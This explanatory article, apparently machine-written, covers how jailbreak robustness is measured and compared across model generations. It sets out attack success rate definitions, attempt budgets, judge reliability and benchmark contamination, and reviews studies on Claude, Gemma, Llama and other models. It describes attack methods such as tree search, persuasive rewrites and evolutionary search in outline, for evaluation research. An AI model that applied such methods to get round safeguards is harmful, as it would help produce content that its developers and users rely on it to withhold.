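# Jailbreak Robustness Across Model Generations: How to Report and Cite Claims of Improvement

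## What does it mean to say that a new model is harder to jailbreak?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce harmful text, so developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for working malware or help with a fraud. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, which was slow. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers came to automate the process, in some cases by having one language model write the attacks on another.

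Developers and outside researchers measure how well a model withstands such inputs by attacking it, which is called red teaming. At release, a developer usually publishes the results in a system card, a document that reports the model's tests and safeguards. Many system cards and papers compare the new model with the one before it, and they often conclude that the new model is more robust, or harder to jailbreak. This claim is based on a percentage, and its meaning depends on how the testers arrived at that percentage.

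### From a harmful request to a percentage

Testers begin with a list of goals. A goal is one harmful request before anyone has applied an attack to it. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used 7,826 goals in ten categories of harm to test three Anthropic models. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used 313. It included a request only if leading models refused it and a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour, which makes the responses easy to check. This selection was a response to flaws in older lists. In one popular set, 24 of the 520 prompts ask for bomb-making instructions, and other sets contain requests that models answer without any jailbreak.

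*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack as a transformation that turns the plain request into a different prompt. A static attack applies a fixed transformation, such as encoding the text, regardless of the model's answers. An adaptive attack changes its next prompt based on those answers; in Franco's study, an uncensored language model rewrote the prompts. An attempt is one attacked prompt and the model's response to it. The attempt budget is the number of attempts that testers allow per goal before they count the goal as resisted.

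The model's response depends on the prompt and on settings such as the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Because of this randomness, the model can refuse a prompt once and comply with the same prompt a minute later.

A judge then decides whether the response counts as a success for the attacker. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. Franco used a panel of five models from five companies and required four votes out of five. Souly and colleagues preferred a graded score:

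score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is either 1 or 0, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A response that does not refuse and is rated 0.5 for specificity and 0.75 for convincingness scores 0.625. A response that agrees to help but offers nothing useful scores 0, the same as a refusal. Judges also make mistakes, which alone can produce an apparent difference between two models.

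Finally, the testers combine the verdicts into an attack success rate (ASR). *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the percentage of test prompts that elicit the harmful behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues consider the name misleading, because in jailbreak studies the rate normally reflects the share of goals reached rather than the share of attacks that worked. Franco divides the number of successes by the number of attempts. Readers therefore have to check which kind of rate each study reports.

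An invented example shows why. Testers try ten goals on an older and a newer model, with three attempts per goal, or thirty attempts per model. On the older model, they succeed on four goals, twice each on two of them and once each on the other two. Only one of those six successes comes on a first attempt. On the newer model, they succeed on two goals, but all three attempts at each goal work.

| | Older model | Newer model |
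|---|---|---|
| ASR by goal, three attempts allowed | 4 of 10 (40%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| ASR by attempt | 6 of 30 (20%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| ASR by goal, one attempt allowed | 1 of 10 (10%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |

All six figures are correct. Depending on the row, the newer model is twice as good, no different, or twice as bad.

What counts as an "attempt" also needs checking, because it can differ within one study. Franco's tree-search attack sends many prompts per goal, but the whole search counts as one attempt, so the denominator is the number of goals, 7,826. For the static attacks in the same study, the denominator is 46,956 because each goal is tried with six transformations and each one counts as an attempt.

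By definition, a jailbreak must also elicit something that the model "would otherwise refuse", but an ASR alone doesn't measure whether the model would have refused the plain request. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, therefore sent each request to eight models both in plain form and under attack. They found unsafe responses to 11.08% of plain requests and 18.65% of attacked ones, and they call the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the resilience gap. For requests about violent crime, the unsafe rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67% under attack, while for sexual content it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. These two categories have similar ASRs but are at opposite ends of the table when ranked by gap. "Harder to jailbreak" could thus mean that attacks succeed less often, or that they add less to the unsafe responses the model gives anyway, and a new model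 can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other.

### The main benchmarks

A benchmark fixes these choices so that different teams can run the same test. Papers still cite three from 2024. Mazeika and colleagues introduced HarmBench after counting at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers. It tested 33 models and defences using 510 harmful behaviours and 18 attack methods. JailbreakBench provided 100 harmful behaviours, a harmless counterpart to each to catch models that refuse too much, and a public collection of attack prompts. StrongREJECT contributed 313 requests and the graded score described above.

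All three are out of date for current models because their first results concern systems such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. Open test sets also become less useful over time because, as Maple and colleagues point out, developers can train against prompts they can read. Later projects address this in different ways. JBDistill regenerates its prompts, SORRY-Bench restricts access to its dataset and issues it in versions, and MLCommons, a consortium that maintains shared AI benchmarks, keeps its attacks secret. Version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark introduced the paired design, which tests requests with and without an attack. Version 0.7 added a classification of attacks, and version 1.0, with 264 requests in eleven hazard categories, is the first complete run. It extends the 2024 benchmarks more than it replaces them, since it covers only single text prompts and models with public weights.

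### What is new, and what is under test

"A new generation" can mean at least three things. It can be a new family of models, as when Anthropic followed Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Fable 5, or a point release, such as Fable 5.1. It can also be an unannounced change, in which the provider alters the model or the filters around it but keeps the same name for the endpoint (the address at which customers reach a hosted model). Chao and colleagues list reliance on "evolving proprietary APIs" as one reason jailbreak results fail to reproduce. A team that tests the same endpoint in March and September may be comparing two generations without knowing it.

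Progress at one of these steps does not guarantee progress at the next. Across the two attack families that Franco ran against all three models, the ASR by attempt was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. A claim that "newer Claude models" are harder to jailbreak would therefore hold for the first step but not the second. The version number also does not indicate how much has changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 release describes Fable 5.1 as a configuration of a new large language model.

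Mazeika and colleagues distinguish model-level defences, which alter the model itself through training or instructions, from system-level defences, such as filters that screen prompts or responses. A bare model and a deployed system with filters can have very different jailbreak success rates, even though a headline may call both by the same name. Fable 5.1 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights but different safeguards, and Anthropic states in each part of the card which of them it tested. On Anthropic's standard safety evaluations, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It handled such requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, the company's chat site. The weights were the same in both settings, so anyone comparing the model with an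 earlier one has to specify the setting.

Sometimes a deployed product uses more than one model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 automatically routes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the older Opus 4.8. Someone who tries to jailbreak Fable 5 with such a request may get Opus 4.8's answer and attribute the result to the wrong generation.

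In Franco's figures for tree search, Opus 4.8 responded to 91.0% of attempts and Fable 5 to only 56.1%. Among the prompts each model answered, the search succeeded at nearly the same rate, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5. Most of Fable 5's lead on that attack therefore came from not replying. Franco worked only from the returned text and could not tell whether the model or a filter was responsible for a missing reply. The difference may not matter to a customer worried about misuse, but it matters a great deal for a paper that attributes the gain to better training.

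### Three kinds of statement

Suppose an older model was jailbroken on 20 of 100 goals and a newer one on 12. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim that someone might base on such a result.

"12 of 100 goals succeeded" is a descriptive statement about the goals, attacks and settings tested and the judge's verdicts. It is true if the testers counted correctly.

"The rate is lower on goals of this kind" is an inferential statement, because it also covers goals beyond the hundred that were tested. The 12% now serves as an estimate of an unobserved quantity, which statisticians call the estimand: the probability that this sort of attack would succeed on a goal of this kind. To support the statement, the testers need goals that represent the kind they have in mind, a difference too large to attribute to chance, and matching conditions in both tests.

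"The model is safer" is an evaluative statement, and better statistics alone will not establish it. It also needs an argument that the estimand captures what people mean by safety. Chouldechova and colleagues draw an analogy to a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive three years on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. Even if the difference holds for all such patients, whether the new treatment is superior also depends on side effects, and perhaps on cost. For language models, Maple and colleagues remark that a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe". Such a system would score perfectly on any list of harmful goals.

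The overclaiming that these critics document is mostly a move from the first kind of statement to the third without the work needed to support the second. This mistake is easy to make because each statement sounds like a rewording of the one before. Souly and colleagues give an example of overclaiming about an attack. An earlier paper had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that only translated requests into a little-spoken language. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the outputs were generally vacuous or incoherent. The 43% may well have been the correct share of outputs that the judge marked as successful, but it was very weak evidence that the attack made GPT-4 dangerous.

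Another study found that attacks on requests about political activities succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented this as a failure to uphold OpenAI's own policy. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed.

Franco's comparison of Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 is more careful, but it still shows how claims get harder to support as they move from description to inference to a judgment about safety. The description is solid. The panel confirmed 426 successes against Fable 5 and 1,282 against Fable 5.1, out of 15,652 attempts each. The inference is weaker because the attacks on Fable 5.1 came from a newer attacker model, so, as Franco says, the study compares pairs of target and attacker. Which model is safer depends on the type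 of harm. On child-safety goals, Fable 5.1 did slightly better, with an attack success rate of 5.02% against 5.15% for Fable 5. Franco concludes that the question should not be answered by naming a single most robust model.

The resilience gap for text systems fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 of Maple and colleagues' benchmark to 7.57 in version 1.0. They write that the drop is not direct evidence of safer models, because the two versions differ in the systems tested, the requests, the attacks and the judge. Version 1.0 included several large models with small or negative gaps, which lowered the average. The mean gap among its three smaller models was about 21 points, close to the version 0.5 figure.

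## Have newer models in fact become more robust?

Some newer models are more robust than the ones they replaced, and others are easier to jailbreak. Researchers who compared recent models with models from 2023 and 2024 report a large gain for the best recent models. Researchers who tracked one model family across releases found gains and then losses. Both findings can be true, because a family can improve over several years and still become less robust from one release to the next. How much to trust either finding depends on how the models were tested.

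### A gain and then a loss in three Anthropic models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with static transformations, tree search, iterative refinement and persuasion. Tree search generates many candidate prompts, scores the target's answers and drops the branches that score poorly. Iterative refinement rewrites a prompt after each refusal. Persuasion reframes the request once, without using any of the target's answers.

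Franco ran only tree search and persuasion against all three models. The study gave up iterative refinement against Fable 5.1 because of the cost and did not run the static attacks on that model. Franco ran each of the two shared attacks once on each of the 7,826 goals, for 15,652 attempts per model.

| Successes confirmed by the judges | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 667 (8.52%) | 393 (5.02%) | 685 (8.75%) |
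| Persuasion | 235 (3.00%) | 33 (0.42%) | 597 (7.63%) |
| Both attacks | 902 (5.76%) | 426 (2.72%) | 1,282 (8.19%) |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The number of successful jailbreaks fell by more than half from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then tripled with Fable 5.1. About two thirds of that increase came from persuasion. A single persuasive rewrite worked against Fable 5.1 almost as often as a full tree search.

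The last two rows exclude attempts that got no reply, and those attempts explain most of Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 under tree search. The gaps stay wide under persuasion, where Fable 5.1's rate is still almost fourteen times Fable 5's. Franco therefore treats the persuasion result as a real regression and the tree-search result as largely a difference in how often the models reply.

These answered-only rates compare the models on different sets of attempts, because each model left different prompts unanswered. If Fable 5 mostly gave no reply to the most dangerous prompts, its 9.74% comes from a less dangerous set of prompts than Opus 4.8's 10.13%. The reply rates that Franco quotes, such as 91.0% for Opus 4.8, also combine the two attacks. For tree search alone, the table implies reply rates of roughly 84% for Opus 4.8, 52% for Fable 5 and 72% for Fable 5.1.

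The loss of robustness at the point release may instead reflect a better attacker, because Franco tested Fable 5.1 in a later round, with the newer attacker model. Franco doubts that this explains the whole gap, since the two attackers are close in size and origin. A better attacker also should not make any category safer, yet the success rate of tree search on child-safety goals fell from 10.17% to 5.49%. And it should help both attacks about equally, but the success rate rose eighteenfold for persuasion and less than doubled for tree search.

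That last argument is weaker than Franco makes it. Franco calls the answered-only gap under tree search "exactly zero", but the study's figures are 9.74% and 12.07%. The argument also assumes that a better attacker would help both kinds of attack equally, which is doubtful. A tree search can recover from a clumsy first prompt on a later branch, while a one-shot attack depends entirely on how well the attacker writes, so a better writer might help the one-shot attack more. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question. Franco has not done this, and defends only the direction of the change, not its exact size.

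The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many of the five judges must agree. Opus 4.8 does slightly worse at one vote (10.39% against 9.91% for Fable 5.1) and at two. Fable 5.1 does worse at four votes and much worse at five (4.11% against 1.37% for Opus 4.8). Fable 5 has the lowest rate at every threshold.

A second change between the rounds makes it unsafe to conclude that Fable 5.1 only looks worse under strict judging. The judges saw only attempts that a scoring model had flagged during the attack, and in the tree search against Fable 5.1 the attacker model did this scoring itself. The judges confirmed 93.8% of the attempts it flagged, compared with 54.4% for Opus 4.8, so the new scorer probably sent them fewer doubtful cases. When one vote is enough, nearly every flagged attempt counts as a success, so the lenient rates mostly reflect how readily each scorer flagged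 attempts.

Rates rose in some categories and fell in others. On cybersecurity goals, the rate fell from 9.24% for Opus 4.8 to 0.28% for Fable 5 and stayed low, at 1.17%, for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation (21.7%), despite having the best overall score. Fable 5.1 reached 45.6% on psychological manipulation, the highest rate for any model in any of the 55 subcategories. Whether the newer models are more robust for an operator's purposes therefore depends on which harms the operator is worried about.

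The two older models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, were also tested with the other attacks. Static transformations succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8 and 17 times against Fable 5, in 46,956 attempts each. Iterative refinement succeeded in 7.66% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 4.70% against Fable 5, but it covered only 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, where a bug stopped the run. Both results are consistent with the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.

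### A similar reversal in Google's Gemma models

The Gemma family shows the same kind of reversal over a longer stretch. *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (Mitra, 2026) tested four generations that Google released between 2024 and 2026. All ran on the same hardware at temperature 0, with one judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

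An evolutionary program generated the attacks, starting from 400 HarmBench requests. It varied the strategy and encoding and kept the best attack it found for each combination of strategy, encoding and category of harm, producing an archive of attacks fitted to one model. Mitra ran the program three times per model with different random seeds. The ASR is the share of archived attacks that succeed against the model they evolved on, so it is not a per-goal or per-attempt rate.

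| ASR on the model's own archive | Gemma 1 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories, mean ± standard deviation | 59.4 ± 3.0% | 45.5 ± 7.2% | 68.7 ± 5.7% | 33.9 ± 1.8% |
| Cybercrime | 97.2% | 72.2% | 100% | 48.1% |
| Harassment | 33.3% | 22.2% | 28.7% | 1.9% |

The figures in brackets are the models' sizes in billions of parameters. ASR changed most for misinformation, rising from 28.7% in Gemma 2 to 99.1% in Gemma 3 and falling only to 76.9% in Gemma 4. Mitra reports that the rise in the overall rate from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 was statistically significant. The drop in the overall rate from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 was larger but not statistically significant, which shows how little can be concluded from three seeds.

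Because each archive was adapted to its own model, the table compares four models under four different sets of prompts. Mitra therefore replayed each archive on the other generations. These transferred attacks worked 49–52% of the time on Gemma 1, 44–46% on Gemma 3 and 14–18% on Gemma 4. The replay is better evidence than the table that Gemma 4 improved, because even attacks adapted to neither Gemma 3 nor Gemma 4 worked much less often on Gemma 4. It gives less support to the claim that Gemma 3 is the weak generation, since transferred attacks worked more often on Gemma 1, although Mitra calls Gemma 3 the easiest target for them.

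Mitra also sent the 400 requests in plain form. The evolved attacks raised the ASR by only 7 to 14 points over this baseline, and the same fall, rise and fall appeared without them. On Gemma 3, roughly 55% to 62% of the plain requests drew a response that the judge called harmful. These responses did not require a jailbreak, so much of the regression was a change in what Gemma 3 would answer when asked directly. A fixed list of requests can therefore reveal the pattern, although Mitra writes that static benchmarks would miss it entirely.

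The judge is the weakest part of the study. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model re-judged 52 stored responses. The two judges agreed on 96.2% of them about whether the model had refused, but on whether the content was harmful their kappa was only 0.15. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, if two judges agreed on 60% of responses and chance would give 53%, kappa would be 0.07 / 0.47, or about 0.15. The small and large judges clearly disagreed on copyright, where the small one marked every response as harmful and the large one marked only half. Fifty-two responses are too few to show whether the large judge would have ranked the four generations in the same order.

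Some category averages also combine results that vary widely between seeds. For cybercrime on Gemma 4, the three seeds gave 2.8%, 50.0% and 91.7% (1, 18 and 33 of the 36 attacks in that category), so readers can conclude very little about the model from the 48.1% average.

Mitra suspects that Gemma 3 lost robustness because it was the first Gemma generation to process images, and that the new architecture disrupted what the model had learned about text in safety training. Gemma 4 also processes images and was much more robust, so processing images cannot by itself reduce robustness. Mitra acknowledges that a different mix of training data or a different safety training method would also explain the result.

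### Size as an alternative explanation

Each Gemma generation is also larger than the one before, so Mitra's data cannot separate the effect of a new generation from the effect of more parameters. A better test compares small and large models of the same generation. Shang and Wei (2025) tested two such pairs from Meta's Llama family in *Evolving Security in LLMs*, using four attacks with 500 samples each. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model resisted two attacks better than the 70-billion version, one worse, and one about equally well. The larger Llama 3.1 model resisted one attack better than the smaller model and the other three about equally well.

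Shang and Wei conclude that size has no clear relation to safety. This makes it less likely that size alone drove the Gemma results, but the models they studied come from another developer and an earlier period, so size alone could still be the explanation.

Their main result is that newer versions were not consistently safer. At similar sizes, Llama 2 resisted every attack better than the newer Llama 3.1. Three successive 7-billion-parameter models from the French company Mistral performed about equally, with the oldest slightly ahead. GPT-4 Turbo was safer than GPT-3.5 Turbo against three attacks but less safe against the fourth. Of the three developers, only OpenAI showed something like the expected progress.

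Shang and Wei suggest that developers put usefulness ahead of safety. Meta's Llama 3 paper describes an effort to balance the two and improve the tone of refusals, and such a model may answer some harmful requests that Llama 2 refused. In one of Shang and Wei's tests, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 declined to answer and had an ASR near zero over 500 samples. If this explanation is right, Llama 2's lead resembles Fable 5's lead under tree search, because in both cases the safer-looking model just engaged less. They did not test the explanation, however, and measuring how often each model refuses harmless requests would have helped.

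They chose their judge more carefully than most studies do. Before the main experiment, they labelled 2,000 responses by hand and compared eight automated judges against the labels. They chose GPT-4o mini, which matched the labels 92.3% of the time. The small Llama model that Mitra used matched them 93.6% of the time, but it sometimes failed to give a usable verdict. Its poor agreement with a larger judge in the Gemma study may therefore come from Mitra's instructions or from the responses in the sample.

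### A large gain for some recent models

The most optimistic account comes from a survey of the field, *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which ran 13 attacks on ten models using 200 HarmBench goals. GPT-4o did most of the judging, a second automated judge checked its verdicts, and human reviewers settled disagreements. The table gives each model's ASR averaged over the 13 attacks.

| Older models | Mean ASR | Newer models | Mean ASR |
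|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.2% | o1-mini | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.6% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 61.9% | Qwen2.5-Max | 35.1% |
| | | DeepSeek-V3 | 61.6% |
| | | Qwen3-235B | 61.8% |

Xu and colleagues describe the change as a "qualitative leap", and their results support this for some models. One automated attack succeeded on 91–97% of goals against each of the four older models. It never succeeded against o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen2.5-Max, and it succeeded on 5% of goals against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among OpenAI's models, the attack success rate fell from 59.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.8% for o1-mini. Xu and colleagues hypothesize that the improvement comes from more extensive red teaming and from training models to reason about safety rules before they answer, but their experiment was not designed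 to test this.

The average for the four older models is 54.8% and for the six newer ones 37.0%. The drop of about 18 points holds within this test, but it combines four newer models that improved on most of the older ones with two that did not improve. Those two, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, scored about as badly as Mistral 7B, the weakest of the older group. Within the Qwen family, the figure fell from 56.6% to 35.1% and then rose to 61.8%, although the three models differ greatly in size. Even the best models remained weak against particular attacks. An attack that hides the request inside another task succeeded on 79.5% of goals against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 66.0% against Llama 3 8B.

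Most of the comparison is also between models from different developers. Mistral 7B is older than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it is also a small open model, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from a company that spends heavily on safety. All ten models are now at least a year old, so the survey provides no direct evidence about the current generation.

### Had the newer models already seen the test?

Developers of the newer models could have trained them on HarmBench's requests, which have been public since early 2024. Xu and colleagues ran two checks for this.

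For the first check, they wrote a new set of goals and filtered out those that resembled HarmBench in wording or meaning. They report that the newer models' gain over the older ones was 40.2 percentage points on HarmBench and 36.0 on the new set, and conclude that the improvement carries over. These figures come from only four models: the older Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, and the newer o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were the two best performers.

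The survey also reports results on the new set for nine of the ten models, all except Gemini. On average, the older models have an ASR of about 48% and the newer ones about 43%. For the same nine models, the gain falls from about 15 points on HarmBench to about 6 on the new goals, a much less reassuring result than the change from 40.2 to 36.0. This suggests that the two best models did become more robust, but that a good part of the newer group's lead depends on the choice of goals. One possible reason is familiarity with the HarmBench goals, but the new goals may also be of a different kind.

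In the other check, Xu and colleagues simulated exposure by training the two older models directly on HarmBench, then attacked them again. The older models' ASR on HarmBench fell from 60.0% to 32.1%, compared with 19.8% for the two newer models. Because the retrained models still did worse, Xu and colleagues attribute the newer models' gains primarily to better data and safety training. The results can also be read less favourably, because exposure alone closed more than two thirds of the original gap.

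The retrained models also improved by 26.1 points on the new set, which they had not seen. Memorisation alone would not produce this gain. Training on HarmBench seems to have taught them to refuse harmful requests more generally, as ordinary safety training does. The check therefore cannot distinguish a leaked benchmark from legitimate training on similar material.

The data also have problems. The thirteen rates for the retrained Mistral model on HarmBench are identical, in the same order, to those for the retrained Qwen model on the new set. This looks like a copying error, and the 26.1-point figure depends on the repeated rates. For the original Qwen model on the new set, one table implies an average of about 52% and another about 62%. Qwen2.5-7B is also an odd choice to represent models that predate HarmBench, because its technical report dates from December 2024. Its training data may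 have included the benchmark even before the retraining.

### Putting the comparisons together

The main evidence for general improvement is that attacks that once worked almost every time now often fail. Static transformations almost never succeed against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The attack that succeeded on more than 90% of goals against the older models in the survey fails against several of their successors. Attacks from earlier Gemma generations mostly fail on Gemma 4. Comparisons over a long enough interval also suggest improvement. Attack success rates are much lower for Gemma 4 than for Gemma 1, and far lower for o1-mini than for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

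Defenders of this view can add that attackers improve too. An 8% attack success rate in 2026 may reflect a much more robust target than the same rate would have in 2023, so a flat rate across years could conceal progress. Other kinds of evidence include the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of how long experts need to break successive models and the leaderboard that the research organisation FAR.AI maintains.

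The case that robustness has changed unevenly rests on comparisons between individual versions. Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5, Gemma 3 worse than Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1 worse than Llama 2. Each result can be challenged, because a newer attacker tested Fable 5.1, an unreliable judge scored Gemma 3, and the Llama models are old. But these flaws differ, and different people ran the studies using different attacks, so no single mistake would explain all three regressions. The results by category strengthen the case, because a model can improve on cybersecurity and get worse on manipulation in the same release.

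The two cases also need different amounts of evidence. "Every new version is more robust than the last" is false if even one of these regressions is real, and it is hard to believe that none of them is. Testing "New versions are usually more robust" would require a representative sample of releases, which none of these studies used. Researchers picked models that were available or interesting, and they are more likely to write a paper about a surprising reversal than a routine gain. The studies therefore can't be used to estimate how often new releases regress.

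They do support the more limited conclusion that the leading developers' models have probably become much harder to break with older automated attacks. In the survey, this holds even for goals outside the standard benchmark. A later release date alone is weak evidence that a model resists attacks better than its predecessor.

| Study | Direction | Size | Coverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
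| Franco | Better, then worse | ASR by attempt: 5.76%, 2.72%, 8.19% | Three Anthropic models, two shared attacks, 7,826 goals | Newer attacker model for Fable 5.1 |
| Mitra | Better, worse, better | ASR by archived attack: 59.4%, 45.5%, 68.7%, 33.9% | Four Gemma generations, one attack method, three seeds | Judges barely agree on harm; size grows with generation |
| Xu and colleagues | Better on average, with two clear exceptions among six newer models | Mean ASR: 54.8% for older models, 37.0% for newer | Ten models, 13 attacks, 200 goals | Compares mostly across developers; lead shrinks on new goals |
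| Shang and Wei | Llama worse, Mistral about level, GPT mostly better | Directions only | Ten models, four attacks, 500 samples per attack | Models several generations old |

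## What has to stay the same when two generations are compared?

A lower attack success rate is evidence of a more robust model only if nothing else about the test could have lowered it. In most published comparisons, something else also changed. Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer attacker model, each Gemma generation was larger than the last, and the survey by Xu and colleagues compared small open models with large commercial ones.

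Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make ASR comparisons meaningful. Conceptual coherence means the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing. Measurement validity means each rate estimates its own quantity accurately. A judge that makes more mistakes on one model than on the other breaks measurement validity, even when everything else matches.

A comparison can lack conceptual coherence even when every measurement is accurate. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a medical trial that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one. More patients survive two years than three, so the new treatment could look better even if it had no effect. No reasonable medical study would do this, but they found the equivalent in well-cited jailbreak papers.

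A significance test would not reveal the problem, because it only checks whether chance could explain the difference. Ten times as many patients would make the mismatched comparison look more certain.

### What an ASR estimates

To check that two rates estimate comparable quantities, testers first have to say what the quantities are. Chouldechova and colleagues do this with a probabilistic threat model. In computer security, a threat model describes what an attacker wants and is able to do. Theirs has three parts:

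- The success criterion settles which responses count as harmful for a given request. It is an ideal standard, such as the verdict an expert on the developer's usage policy would reach.
- The goal distribution describes which harmful requests the attacker might make, and in what proportions.
- The conditions cover the rest of the attack, including the attacker's resources, what the attacker knows about the model, and which methods the attacker may use.

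Testers use a list of goals to represent the distribution and a judge to approximate the criterion, because they observe neither directly. They also need a rule for combining several attempts at one goal into a single verdict. Once these are set, the estimand is the probability that an attack under these conditions succeeds on a goal from this distribution.

A team might estimate the probability that at least one of ten fixed transformations, each sent once at temperature 1 with no system prompt, gets usable help with a fraud. If the team allows twenty transformations, or adds the system prompt of a commercial chat site, it is estimating a different probability, though a paper could call either one the attack success rate (ASR).

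Chouldechova and colleagues list six different quantities that jailbreak papers report as attack success rate (ASR). Even the label "Top-1" has two meanings. Some researchers count a goal as reached if any of their transformations works on it, while others calculate a rate for each transformation and report the highest. If a team has two transformations and each works on a different half of the goals, the first method gives an ASR of 100% and the second gives 50%.

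The mix of goals in the test set matters too. Maple and colleagues found unsafe rates of 1.56% for plain requests about violent crime and 20.31% for those about sexual content. At those rates, a test set with nine violent-crime requests for every one about sexual content would give an overall rate of 3.4%, and the opposite mix would give 18.4%. If a benchmark's mix of categories changes between two model releases, the overall rate can change substantially even if the models don't.

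### How the attempt budget changes the rate

The attempt budget is easy to overlook, and a mismatch in it can produce very large errors. Suppose that each attempt on a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

success within K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

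If each attempt has a success probability of p = 2% on every goal against an older model and p = 1% against a newer one, attacks on the newer model succeed half as often per attempt.

| Attempts per goal (older / newer) | ASR by goal, older | ASR by goal, newer | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 50% lower |
| 10 / 10 | 18.3% | 9.6% | 48% lower |
| 100 / 100 | 86.7% | 63.4% | 27% lower |
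| 500 / 500 | almost 100% | 99.3% | less than 1% lower |
| 10 / 1 | 18.3% | 1.0% | 95% lower |
| 1 / 10 | 2.0% | 9.6% | almost five times higher |

Comparing two models is fair when both get the same number of attempts, but the result still depends on that number. At 100 attempts, the attack success rate is 87% for the older model and 63% for the newer one, and at 500 an attacker succeeds against both almost every time. If the older model gets ten attempts and the newer model gets one, the rates are 18% and 1%. That looks like a reduction of about 95%, but the success rate per attempt fell by only 50%, from 2% to 1%. A team could make this mistake innocently, for instance by making fewer attempts on the newer model because it costs more to query.

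The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but they often aren't. At temperature 0, a model gives much the same answer every time, so repeating a prompt adds little. An adaptive attack uses each refusal to improve the next prompt, so later attempts may work more often than early ones. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) add in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that, because goals differ in difficulty, putting the average p into the formula generally gives the wrong answer.

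Suppose p is 4% for half of the goals and zero for the other half. The average is still 2%. After 100 attempts per goal, the attacker has succeeded on about 98% of the vulnerable half and none of the rest, so the ASR is 49% rather than 87%.

When some goals are easier to jailbreak than others, the ranking of two models can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Suppose each attempt on Model A has a 1% chance of success on every goal, while each attempt on Model B has a 20% chance on one goal in ten and no chance on the others. After one attempt per goal, Model A looks better, with an ASR of 1% against 2%. After 100 attempts, its ASR is 63% and Model B's is 10%. Which model is more robust depends on how many attempts attackers make, so results at a single attempt budget are not enough to rank them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest plotting success against the number of attempts instead.

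They also measured how much repetition alone can achieve by sending 50 harmful requests in plain form to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. With one response per request, their automated judge found no successes. With 100 responses per request at the same temperature, it found at least one success on half of the requests. Nobody had validated this judge, but an informal manual review gave a similar figure, about 42%. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models.

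In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model. A rewriting attack succeeded on 64% of goals and a fictional-scenario attack on 32%. They then cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one and allowed the fictional-scenario attack five responses instead of one. The rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16%, and the fictional-scenario attack's rose to 66%. Fewer searches also gave the rewriting attack fewer starting points, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

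### A one-shot rate against a best-of-392 rate

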